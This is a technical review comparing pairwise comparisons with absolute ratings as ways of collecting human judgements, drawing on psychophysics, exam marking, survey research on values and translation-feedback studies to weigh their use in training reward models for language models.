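The results for essays may not apply to every kind of work. Han (2021), in *Analytic rubric scoring versus comparative judgment*, found that comparison did worse than a rubric for judging spoken interpreting, where a judge cannot look back and forth between two performances as with two essays. The timings also leave out the time spent writing a mark scheme and training people to use it. Comparisons usually need less of both, so they could take less time overall for a school with one class of essays, even if an exam board with thousands of scripts would do better with several quick marks.

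## When a less noisy judgement is worth more

The exam studies compared particular mark schemes with particular ways of comparing essays, so their results may not carry over to other judgements. Premise 2, that lower error gives better estimates for the same effort, can be generalised by weighing the error in a judgement against how much the judgement can convey. A comparison can convey at most one bit and a score from 1 to 7 at most 2.8 bits, and errors reduce these amounts. If the two answers to a comparison are equally likely and the judge is wrong 6% of the time, each comparison conveys about 0.67 bits. If she is wrong 40% of the time, each conveys about 0.03 bits, and she would need more than twenty of them to convey as much as one comparison at the 6% error rate.

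In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people compare two items by scoring each in their heads and reporting the higher score. If they did, estimates from comparisons could never beat the best estimates from scores, because anyone who has the two scores can already work out the comparison. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data measure.

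### Seven tasks for paid workers

The researchers recruited 100 people for each of seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly assigned each worker to score the items one at a time or compare them in pairs. Five tasks had right answers: the share of a box that a circle filled, the frequency of a piano note, the age of a person in a photograph, the distance between two American cities, and the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. In the other two, workers gave their opinions on how good a product's taglines were and how relevant images were to the search query "Internet".

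To compare the two methods directly, the researchers converted each worker's scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive items she had scored higher. They counted a tie as half an error. For taglines and images, "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, reported revised figures for the same seven tasks, and the 2016 journal version keeps them. Each cell below lists the number for comparing, then the number for scoring.

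| Task | Errors, 2014 | Errors, revised | Median seconds per task, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 144 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 / 525 |
| Relevance of images | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 |
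| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 |

In the 2014 figures, comparing produced fewer errors on every task, and the gap was widest for city distances. In the revised figures, that gap is only three percentage points, and scoring does slightly better on taglines. Neither later version explains the changes where it presents the new numbers. Two of the times also changed, but comparing was faster on all seven tasks in every version.

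Each worker's scores were compared only with her own other scores, so her severity cancelled out, as it does in a pairwise comparison. The table is therefore a direct test of premise 1, that a single comparison contains less error than a single rating. The premise clearly holds for circles and piano notes, which are close to the stimuli psychophysicists use.

These results are harder to apply to chatbot answers because most of the "scores" were estimates of physical quantities. A worker may hear at once that one note is higher than another without knowing the frequency of either in hertz, but someone who rates a summary from 1 to 7 doesn't need to know a unit of measurement. Only the taglines, scored out of 10, and the images, scored out of 100, called for ratings of quality, and on those two tasks comparing had at most a small advantage. The spelling task may also be informative, because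 a worker has to look for the mistakes in both paragraphs to say which has more, and that is most of the work of scoring them. An annotator who checks two summaries for invented findings has to do much the same.

Workers took 251 seconds to compare the ten taglines in a task and 342 seconds to score them. If each tagline appeared in one pair, the comparison task required five answers and the scoring task ten, so each comparison took longer than each score (about 50 seconds against 34).

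### Estimates from five workers

A developer cares less about the error in one judgement than about the estimates that many judgements produce. Shah and colleagues therefore drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the value of every item from their answers, and repeated this 100 times for each of the three tasks whose data allowed it. They rescaled the values to run from −1 to 1, then calculated the average squared error and the rank correlation with the true order, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

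| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave the better order on all three tasks. On distances, they also had about half the squared error of scores, but on spelling their error was 0.008 higher. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.04 that Shah and colleagues later reported for each of the two spelling figures. Most of the estimates were also poor. If the true values were evenly spread, placing every item in the middle would give a squared error of about 0.4, and only the comparisons of distances did much better than that.

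The result for distances also conflicts with the revised error rate. Workers whose scores put 20% of pairs in the wrong order should each have a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the true order, and pooling five workers' scores should normally raise it. The pooled scores had a correlation of only 0.085, close to what the old error rate of 46% implies. Perhaps the researchers revised the error rates but not the estimates, or perhaps a few wild guesses in miles distorted the averages. Either way, the distance result is weak evidence that comparisons are twice as good.

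### Why the noise levels decide

Shah and colleagues also proved how the error in each kind of estimate shrinks as judgements accumulate. Suppose there are $d$ items and $n$ judgements, with scores spread evenly over the items, or comparisons spread evenly over all possible pairs. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the error in one score, and $\sigma_o$ the standard deviation of the error in the difference that a judge perceives between two items. Given enough data, the best method of estimation has an average squared error per item, in the worst case, of

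$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: } C\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

The multiplier $C$ depends on how far apart the items are relative to $\sigma_o$, but not on $d$ or $n$. Doubling the number of judgements halves both errors, and doubling the number of items doubles them, so one-bit answers do not fall further behind scores as the number of items grows. If scores are the better choice for 1,000 judgements, they are still the better choice for a million, provided that the noise stays the same.

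The theorem does not locate the point at which the balance tips, because the proof only puts $C$ between two limits. These are $0.0008\kappa$ and $5/\kappa^2$, with

$$\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,\big(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big)$$

where $B$ is the furthest that any item can lie from the average and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If $B$ equals $\sigma_o$, then $C$ could be anything from about 0.00002 to about 10,000. In simulations of that case, Shah and his co-authors found multipliers no higher than about 9 for well-chosen pairs. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later improved the lower limits, which narrows the range from one side.

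Unlike the accuracy of scores, the accuracy of comparisons also depends on which pairs the judges see. If judges compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the worst-case error is larger than it would be if comparisons were spread evenly across pairs, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of items.

Shah and colleagues concluded from the theorem that, before choosing a method, a researcher should collect a small sample of both kinds of judgement on items whose true values are known and measure the noise in each. Chatbot answers rarely have known values, but a developer could plant invented findings in good summaries and count how often annotators fail to prefer the original.

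### A worked threshold

A simpler calculation, made for this report and not taken from Shah and colleagues' papers, gives a definite threshold for two nearly equal answers. It uses Thurstone's model, in which the annotator picks the answer that looks better to her at that moment, and assumes that all errors are independent. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the error in her impression of each answer when she compares, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the error when she rates.

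Two nearly equal answers each win about half of their comparisons, so after $N$ comparisons the observed win rate has a variance of $1/(4N)$. Near 50%, the win rate changes by about $0.28/s$ for each unit of difference in quality. Dividing the variance by the square of that slope gives the variance of the estimated difference:

$$\frac{1/(4N)}{(0.28/s)^2} \approx \frac{\pi s^2}{N}$$

In a large sample, then, each comparison counts as a measurement of the difference with a variance of $\pi s^2$. One rating of each answer measures the same difference with a variance of $2\sigma^2$. The comparison is more informative only if

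$$\pi s^2 < 2\sigma^2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s < \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

If seeing the answers together makes no difference to the error, a comparison provides only 64% as much information as the two ratings. Seeing them together must therefore reduce the error by at least a fifth for the comparison to provide as much information as the ratings.

This is a stricter condition than premise 1. In 2015, Shah and colleagues inferred from the lower error rates of comparisons that $\sigma_o < \sigma$. In the journal version, they corrected this to $\sigma_o < \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, because the difference between two scores contains two errors. In the notation used here, the corrected result means only that $s < \sigma$. An annotator with $s = 0.9\sigma$ would make fewer mistakes when comparing than when rating, but a developer would still learn more from her ratings.

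Their revised error rates roughly indicate where real tasks fall. If every pair of items in a task had the same true gap, $s$ would be about 0.61σ for circles, 0.66σ for piano notes and 0.88σ for city distances. If the gaps were normally distributed, it would be about 0.32σ, 0.56σ and 0.81σ. On either assumption, circles and notes meet the threshold and distances narrowly miss it.

The threshold moves when the conditions change:

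- **Unequal answers.** If the better answer wins 84% of the time, $s$ must be below 0.66σ. If it wins 98% of the time, $s$ must be below 0.36σ, because the result of the comparison is almost certain in advance and the ratings still measure the distance.
- **A single decision.** Someone who will see only one judgement of a pair, and wants only to pick the better answer, should use a comparison whenever $s$ is below σ. The distance doesn't matter to her.
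- **Many linked items.** On a scale of many similar items, as in an exam, each comparison also depends on the opponent's error. For the same number of readings, $s$ must be below about 0.56σ.
- **Time.** If $s$ equals σ, the comparison of two answers still wins per hour when it takes less than 64% of the time needed to rate both.

Walland and Benton's study provides a check on the case of many linked items. If comparing did nothing to reduce error, three ratings per essay should be worth about $3\pi$, or 9.4, appearances in comparisons. They found that three quick levels-only marks had the same predictive value as ten comparisons. The closeness of the match means little, because each method was used on different essays and the calculation ignores severity, but there is no sign in the results that comparing reduced the error.

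Comparing often saves enough time to matter. In the revised figures from Mechanical Turk, it took 44% to 60% as long as scoring on six of the seven tasks. On those tasks, comparing would therefore have been the better use of workers' time for isolated pairs of nearly equal items, even if it had not reduced error. For taglines, comparing took 73% as long and produced slightly more disagreement, so scoring was probably the better choice.

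So far, one annotator has rated both answers. If two different annotators rate one answer each, their severity no longer cancels. When severity varies between annotators with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the variance of the difference becomes $2\sigma^2 + 2\tau^2$. With $s$ equal to σ, the comparison is then better if

$$\pi\sigma^2 < 2\sigma^2 + 2\tau^2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \tau > 0.76\,\sigma$$

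If chance errors on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, this means that annotators' severity must vary by more than about three quarters of a point, which is plausible for a large, loosely trained workforce. But a developer can remove the effect of severity without collecting comparisons, by having the same annotator rate both answers and using only the difference between the two ratings. InstructGPT's annotators worked similarly, each scoring all the outputs for a prompt before ranking them.

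### What a pairwise label leaves out

The threshold concerns how accurately a developer can estimate the difference between two answers by combining many labels. A single pairwise label does not record the size of that difference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need this information because training a language model involves trade-offs between prompts.

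Their example compares two models on three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes. On the other two prompts, model B's answers are slightly better written. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But avoiding the medical error might be worth 100 units and each stylistic improvement only 0.2, so almost anyone would choose model A.

They turn the example into an impossibility theorem: no algorithm can always pick the best available model from pairwise labels alone, however many labels it has. In the proof, two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. One model is better on the first prompt and another on the second. Both developers would record identical pairwise labels, so any algorithm would give them the same model, which would be wrong for one of them.

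The proof assumes that the labels carry no information about strength of preference, but under the Bradley–Terry model the consistency of the choices does indicate strength. Whitfill and Slocum reply that inconsistency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements have win rates near 100%. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is not enough to calculate a win rate. A reward model can still pool labels from similar pairs, but pooling cannot distinguish between two kinds of improvement that win equally often.

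To choose between models, the developer needs a common unit across prompts, so that an improvement of 5 on one prompt is worth five improvements of 1 elsewhere. The prompts don't need a common zero point, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the choice unchanged.

### Asking how much better

To get such a unit, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, taken from real chatbot conversations and an earlier dataset. Nobody actually paid, and the researchers divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to allow for different ideas of what is expensive. If $w$ is the stated amount, training reduces

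$$\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-}) - w\big)^2$$

so the reward model learns the size of each difference as well as its direction.

The annotator still sees two responses, so these are not absolute ratings. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because a score of 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as a score of 1. But a developer would use the difference between two ratings, not their ratio, and an annotator who rates the medical answers 7 and 1 and the stylistic ones 7 and 6 has given a lot of information about the relative importance of the two choices. None of the paper's three training experiments includes ratings, so they can't show whether money works better than ratings.

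The experiments compare the new payment-based method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise labels without a separate reward model. In the most informative experiment, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. The payment-based method selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83%. Knowing the strength of preference therefore helped, though pairwise labels were enough in most cases. The test may favour the payment-based method, because an annotator who has just priced three improvements can choose a model by adding up the prices.

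In a second experiment, an existing reward model provided the labels, and training on strengths produced an average reward 50% higher than DPO's. Those labels gave the exact size of every difference, which no person could do. With human labels, the gains were smaller. Training on strengths favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. When the researchers weighted each pair by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed in style, DPO did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. The method is meant to give up small improvements like these for larger ones.

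Developers who want to keep comparisons can recover part of the lost information with a graded scale. Annotators then mark one answer as slightly better or much better, as they did for HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of judgements on chatbot answers. The Bradley–Terry loss needs little change to accept such labels. The developer can record a weak preference as 0.8 instead of 1, and training then aims for odds of 4 to 1, which is a gap of 1.39 between the two scores.

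*Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) tested labels between 0 and 1 on simulated robots and reported higher rewards than with labels that allowed only a win, a loss or a tie. This is weak evidence about people, because a program generated the labels from the robots' known rewards. The program also set the strength of each label by how well the winner had performed rather than by how far it was ahead, so two excellent and nearly identical performances would have produced a strong preference.

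Graded comparisons also have some of the problems of rating. An annotator's general severity cancels out, but one annotator may call an answer "much better" far more readily than another. Dividing by each annotator's standard deviation corrects for this only if they all see similar pairs. If one annotator happened to get more medical questions, the division would scale down her real concerns.

Even so, Whitfill and Slocum's annotators said that naming an amount made each judgement only about 6–10% slower. In the notation of the worked threshold, an annotator who could report the difference she perceives without adding any error would reduce the variance from $\pi s^2$ to $2s^2$, giving 57% more information per judgement. Stewart and colleagues' work on tones suggests that turning a difference into a number does add error. But with so small a slowdown, the number is worth having unless the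 added error has a standard deviation of more than about $0.95s$, which is nearly as large as the error in her impression of each answer.

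## Ratings and rankings in surveys, and whether they measure the same thing

Comparing how much information comparisons and ratings provide makes sense only if both measure the same quality, as premise 3 claims. Experiments with tones can't test this premise, because listeners are plainly judging pitch whether they compare two tones or name the pitch of one. Survey researchers encountered the problem when they studied personal values. There is no independent measure of how much a parent values obedience, so when a rating and a ranking disagree, researchers can't check which is right.

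### When everything is important

In 1980 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, asked about 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity. Interviewers gave a third of the 1,468 respondents a card listing the qualities and asked how important each one was, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" important. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) found in *Satisficing* that almost 10% of these respondents gave all 13 qualities the same rating and 42% gave the same rating to at least nine, a pattern survey researchers call non-differentiation.

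Some of these respondents may have meant what they said, since a parent can sincerely believe that honesty, responsibility and self-control are all extremely important. Krosnick and Alwin suspected that many others were saving effort by picking a reasonable point on the scale and using it for everything. They called this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

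The survey gave this suspicion mixed support. Less educated respondents, for whom Krosnick and Alwin expected the task to be harder, varied their ratings less. The average variance of a person's 13 ratings was 0.32 among those who had not finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates. But parents differentiated no more than people without children, although the topic should have mattered more to them. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of work on questionnaires, provides better evidence. It reports that non-differentiation is more common towards the end of a questionnaire, which fatigue would explain but a sincere belief that all values matter equally would not.

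Questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement have a related problem called acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Across ten studies in Krosnick's review, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. The tendency is fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.75 between measurements a month apart, so a questionnaire that partly measures it can give reliable results that are not valid.

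Ranking prevents both habits, because a respondent who must put 13 qualities in order can't put them all at the top, and one who must choose between a statement and its opposite can't agree with both. Respondents can still answer without thinking, though. People who read a list of options tend to favour the early ones, according to Krosnick, and an annotator who doesn't care which summary is better can always pick the one on the left. A researcher can easily spot a column of identical ratings, but has to shuffle the options or repeat some questions to detect careless choices.

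### The same averages with a different structure

The other respondents in the 1980 survey ranked the 13 qualities instead of rating them. They chose the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. This sorted the qualities into five levels, scored from 5 for the most valued to 1 for the least. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) used the experiment to compare the two formats, and concluded that they put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole but differed in how the values related to one another.

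*The Measurement of Values for Children*, an unsigned working paper on the same experiment, gives detailed figures for 655 parents who ranked the 13 qualities and 318 who rated them. The table shows five of the qualities.

| Quality | Rankers who put it in their top three | Raters who called it "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Good sense and sound judgement | 41.1% | 40.3% |
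| Obedience to parents | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| Neatness and cleanliness | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Acting as a boy or girl should | 3.4% | 24.8% |

Ratings and rankings put the qualities in nearly the same order by average score (rank correlation 0.966), with honesty first and acting as a boy or girl should last in both. The formats differed most on the less popular qualities. Rankers could name only three qualities as the most desirable, whereas the average rater called more than four extremely important. A quarter of raters called cleanliness extremely important, but few rankers chose it as one of their three.

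The two formats also produced different relationships between the values. In earlier studies based on rankings, the sociologist Melvin Kohn had found that parents fall along a single scale, from those who value self-direction (qualities such as curiosity and good judgement) to those who value conformity (obedience, manners and cleanliness). The rankings in the 1980 survey reproduced this scale. In the ratings, however, parents who valued self-direction highly also tended to value conformity highly, and the working paper reports a correlation of 0.68 between the two.

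That figure depends on how the analyst treats people who rate everything highly. The published article used a model with an extra factor for this tendency, and Krosnick and Alwin later reported that the correlation between the two values was weakly negative (−0.12) when the model included this factor. The samples in the two analyses were not identical, but the difference in results suggests that researchers could use much the same ratings to argue that the two values go together or that they slightly conflict.

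To find out which format was more valid, the working paper tested how well parents' occupation, education, income, race and religion predicted each set of answers. These characteristics accounted for 44% of the variance in the contrast between self-direction and conformity when parents ranked, and 27% when they rated. This favours rankings, but less than it seems to, because researchers had used earlier rankings to work out which parents value conformity. A new set of rankings was therefore more likely to fit their expectations.

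Krosnick and Alwin then tested whether non-differentiation explained the disagreement. They removed the people who had rated all 13 qualities the same, then those who had rated 12 the same, and so on down to eight. With all of these people removed, the correlation between self-direction and conformity moved from −0.12 to −0.47, and the link between education and self-direction strengthened from 0.15 to 0.35. The published version of this work, *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988), concludes that ranking may be the better method for measuring values.

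However, removing these respondents can produce a negative correlation even if everyone answered carefully. Suppose people rate two qualities, giving each a 4 or a 5, and all four combinations are equally common, so the ratings are uncorrelated. If a researcher removes everyone who gave equal ratings, only people who gave one quality a 4 and the other a 5 remain, and the correlation becomes −1. The effect would be weaker with 13 qualities but probably in the same direction. Krosnick and Alwin found that the variance of each value had not grown as the sample shrank, but the variances don't change in the two-quality example either, so their check does not rule out this explanation.

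Krosnick's review covers a wider set of studies and also favours rankings. It reports that rankings are more reliable than ratings, that people skip fewer items when they rank, and that rankings agree better with outside measures when the two formats give different results. Ratings are faster, and people enjoy them more. The working paper cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long. Pasek and Krosnick (2009), in *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design in Political Science*, recommend rankings when a researcher wants to know how people order the items, but accept that ratings are fine if every item deserves the same score.

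The evidence on validity is less one-sided than the review suggests. The working paper mentions a 1980 study by Rankin and Grube that found slightly higher predictive validity for ratings, meaning that they better predicted something else about the person. Krosnick cites that study for the reliability of rankings but leaves out its result on validity. *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) also reports that ratings were more valid, based on the same people ranking and rating 42 values. This design avoids a weakness of the 1980 survey, in which nobody used both formats.

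A Dutch survey of work values may help explain why such studies disagree. *Similarities Between Ranking and Rating Measures of Values Preferences* groups respondents with similar priorities. Some groups appeared in both the ratings and the rankings, but others appeared in only one. The choice of format may therefore matter a great deal for some people and hardly at all for others, in which case a study's average result would depend on who takes part.

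### What a ranking hides

Suppose two parents rate the importance of honesty, good manners and curiosity from 1 to 7. One gives them 7, 6 and 5, and the other gives them 3, 2 and 1. If they rank the values instead, with three points for first place, both parents' scores are 3, 2 and 1, even though the ratings suggest that one parent cares far more about all three.

Rankings are ipsative data, which means each person's scores must add up to the same total. Here the total is always 6, so the scores can show how a parent's concern is divided but not how much of it there is. A researcher can turn ratings into ipsative data by subtracting each person's average. This changes both parents' ratings to 1, 0 and −1, which removes any difference in how generously they use the scale, but also any real difference in how much they care.

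A researcher who sees only the ratings can't distinguish a parent with strong values from one who tends to rate everything highly. An exam board can estimate an examiner's severity by comparing her marks with those her colleagues gave the same essays, but each parent is reporting her own values, which nobody else has access to.

The fixed total also creates negative correlations. Suppose a parent comes to value curiosity more than honesty, without caring any less about honesty. Curiosity then moves up to first place, and honesty has to lose a point. To see how large this effect is, let $k$ be the number of scores, $v$ the variance of each, and $c$ the average covariance between two of them. Because the total never changes, its variance is zero:

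$$kv + k(k-1)c = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The average correlation between scores is therefore −0.5 for three values and −0.08 for thirteen, whatever people think about them.

Adding scores together makes the effect much larger. If a researcher adds up the scores of $a$ qualities, and separately those of $b$ others, and people order all $k$ qualities at random, the two totals have a correlation of

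$$-\sqrt{\frac{ab}{(k-a)(k-b)}}$$

In the 1980 ratings, three qualities clearly belonged to conformity and five to self-direction. With 13 qualities, the formula gives a correlation of −0.43. Even if parents ranked the qualities at random, their rankings would appear to show a strong conflict between conformity and self-direction.

The working paper avoids this mistake by fitting the rankings with a statistical model that allows for the fixed total. The model finds patterns that random rankings would not produce, such as obedience and cleanliness rising and falling together. But it can't recover how highly parents value the qualities overall, and the paper notes that its estimates are only relative. Parents at the self-direction end of the line may think little of obedience, or they may value it highly and value curiosity even more.

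Ratings and rankings therefore measure different things. A parent who gives both obedience and curiosity a 7 may still choose curiosity when her child refuses to stop asking questions. Her ranking predicts what she will give up better than her ratings do, but it is a worse guide to whether she cares about obedience at all.

Pairwise labels share this limitation because their scale has no fixed zero point. If a developer improved all of a chatbot's answers equally, comparisons among the new answers would not show the change. Ratings might show it, unless annotators also raised their standards.

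### Rating people against other people

In *Is It All Relative?*, Goffin and Olson (2011) reviewed research on judgements about people, including their personality traits, attitudes and performance at work. They compared absolute ratings with comparative ratings, which judge someone in relation to other individuals or a group. They found evidence across industrial, social and personality psychology that comparative ratings were more valid.

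A comparative rating in this sense is still given on a scale. For example, a manager might rate how punctual an employee is compared with the rest of her team. The review therefore does not show that choosing between two people works better than scoring each one. It is consistent with the idea, drawn from Laming's work, that a judgement improves when the researcher specifies what the judge should compare against.

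Some of this evidence is firmer than the studies of values, because researchers can check ratings of employees against records such as sales. But these checks also suit comparative ratings, because a correlation with sales shows whether the manager put the employees in the right order, and would be the same if she had scored everyone two points too high. An airline that must decide whether any of its trainees is ready to fly needs to know each trainee's level of skill, which a comparison with the other trainees can't provide. Five experiments in *How are personality judgments made?* show that even ordinary ratings of personality depend partly on the rest of the group.

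Comparative ratings may be more valid because they prompt more thought. In *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, Carver, Goffin and Factor (2019) asked people to describe how they had rated their own work. For relative ratings, people described first evaluating their performance and then comparing it with that of a reference group. For absolute ratings, they described a single, less thorough step. If these descriptions are accurate, comparing adds a step to an absolute judgement instead of replacing it. The evidence is only suggestive, because it relies on people's accounts of their own thinking, which Pasek and Krosnick warn are usually no more accurate than guesses about somebody else.

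### Choosing the best and the worst

Ranking 13 items is slow, and comparing them two at a time takes many questions. Best–worst scaling is a compromise in which a judge sees a few items, often four, and picks the best and the worst. If she sees summaries A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, she prefers A to the other three, and B and C to D. That settles five of the six pairs, but not whether she prefers B or C. In the simplest scoring method, an item's score is the number of times judges picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, all divided by the number of times it appeared.

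A question that asks a judge to choose the best and worst of four items has 12 possible answers, because any of the four can be best and any of the other three can be worst. One answer can therefore convey at most 3.6 bits, compared with one bit for a comparison of two items, but the judge has to read four items instead of two. Rating all four items from 1 to 7 could convey up to 11.2 bits. Errors would reduce the information from either method.

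A fair test of best–worst scaling has to take this reading into account. A hundred best–worst questions with four items each require 400 readings, while a hundred ratings require 100. If the items are single words, the difference hardly matters, and a researcher can reasonably compare equal numbers of judgements. If they are long chatbot responses, reading takes most of the time, and equal numbers of judgements would favour best–worst scaling. The judge would also have to keep four long responses in mind at once.

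Like rankings, best–worst scores can't show whether a respondent values all the items highly or values none of them much. Each question adds one point to the item chosen as best and takes one away from the item chosen as worst, so if all items appear equally often, their scores add up to zero.

Survey researchers can combine ranking with rating to keep some information about how much each item matters to a respondent. In one method, respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate the whole list. With lists of both 9 and 18 values, they put fewer values at the top of the scale than people who only rated. Choosing first seems to make people think about differences between the values, while the ratings still let them say they care strongly about several.

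### Side by side and alone

Ratings and rankings can differ in the judgements they produce, as well as in how they record them. The psychologist Christopher Hsee distinguishes joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one option or sees them on separate occasions. Someone can prefer A to B in joint evaluation yet value B more highly when she sees each alone. Hsee attributes this to some features being hard to evaluate without something to compare them with.

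Suppose the value of a summary to an annotator is its fluency, from 1 to 7, plus the number of the article's main points it covers. She hasn't read the article. Summary A is a little clumsy but covers nine points, and summary B is fluent but covers five.

| | Fluency | Points covered | Value with both features known | Value when she assumes seven points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 4 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
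| Summary B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 13 |

She can judge the fluency of a single summary because she has read a lot of good and bad prose. But she doesn't know whether five points is a lot for this article, so she assumes that each summary covers a typical number, say seven. She gives B a higher score when she rates them separately. When she sees the two together, she notices that A reports findings B leaves out, and she prefers A.

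The annotator in this example would give the same answers next month, and so would a colleague with the same tastes. Ratings and comparisons can therefore both be perfectly reliable and still put the summaries in opposite orders. When the formats disagree, as they often have for chatbot answers, a developer can't assume that noise in the ratings explains the difference.

Repeating the judgements in each format helps separate noise from a real difference in what the formats measure. If two measures capture the same quality and their errors are independent, the correlation between them should be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, that is 0.85. If the observed correlation is only 0.5, the formats probably measure partly different things. When Ofqual's examiners judged history answers, marking and paired comparison correlated at 0.85,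 so any such difference was small. Examiners have seen many answers to the same question, so they already know what a typical one covers and have less need for a second answer as a comparison.

The argument for comparison is that it makes less obvious features easier to judge. The annotator in the example wanted a summary that covered the main points, but she could apply that preference only when she saw two summaries. Comparison can also expose mistakes. If one summary says that the parrots lived for 40 years and the other says 60, she learns that at least one is wrong, which she couldn't have learned from either summary alone.

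The case for separate evaluation is that people mostly use things one at a time. Someone comparing two pairs of loudspeakers in a shop may pay extra for slightly deeper bass. At home, with only one pair, she may never notice it, and would have been happier with the pair that looked better in her living room. Similarly, most people who ask a chatbot for a summary read only one. If a comparison leads an annotator to reward a small difference in polish that no reader would notice, the label records a preference that has little to do with how people use summaries.

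Whether ratings or comparisons are the better guide depends on whether a feature matters to people who don't notice it. Deeper bass doesn't benefit a listener who can't tell it is there. But a missing drug warning can harm a patient who never learns that another answer included it, so a comparison that reveals the omission is closer to what she would want. Chatbot answers differ in both kinds of feature, and an annotator comparing them may be swayed by polish as easily as by the warning.

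## Tests of ratings and comparisons on language-model outputs

Premise 4 is that people judge the outputs of language models more reliably by comparing them than by rating them, and that reward models trained on those comparisons are better than those trained on ratings. The main experiments with human labels date from 2018 to 2024, and the systems they tested are now obsolete. Their findings about people may still hold, but a current model trained on the same labels could behave differently.

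### Machine translation

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler asked university students fluent in German and English to judge translations of German sentences from TED talks. Two systems had each translated the same 400 sentences. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Another 14 saw both translations of a sentence together and chose the better one or said they had no preference. Some items came up twice, so the researchers could also check whether each student judged them the same way both times.

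The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between students, with each student's scores standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Within one student | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between students, keeping only the most self-consistent | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Between students, leaving out the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

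Before any filtering, agreement between students was equally modest in both formats. After standardising to correct for differences in how severely students rated, agreement was slightly higher for ratings than for comparisons. Students who compared were more consistent with their own judgements, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). They also found their task slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy.

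The filtered figures deserve less weight. Kreutzer and colleagues removed the least consistent students, which left 8 of the 16 who rated, with a reliability of 0.51, and only 5 of the 14 who compared, with a reliability of 0.39. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later account of the experiment, reports only these two figures and concludes that ratings are more reliable. Comparisons come out slightly ahead if the most disputed translations are removed instead of the least consistent students.

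Students who compared translations were fairly consistent with themselves but not with one another. Carelessness would have lowered both kinds of agreement, so it seems more likely that they had stable but different views about which errors matter, with one usually choosing the fluent translation and another the one that kept the meaning. Comparing does not remove such differences, and Kreutzer and colleagues point out that analysts cannot standardise pairwise labels as they do scores. The students said that the hardest pairs contained two similar or similarly bad translations.

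The two columns of the table also measure slightly different things. Students who rate can agree that the systems translated one sentence well and another badly, which raises α even if they disagree about which translation of each sentence is better. In the comparisons, students judge only translations of the same sentence against each other. A reward model usually chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons test the more relevant skill. However, the researchers picked pairs that differed widely on an automatic measure of quality, which should have made comparing easier.

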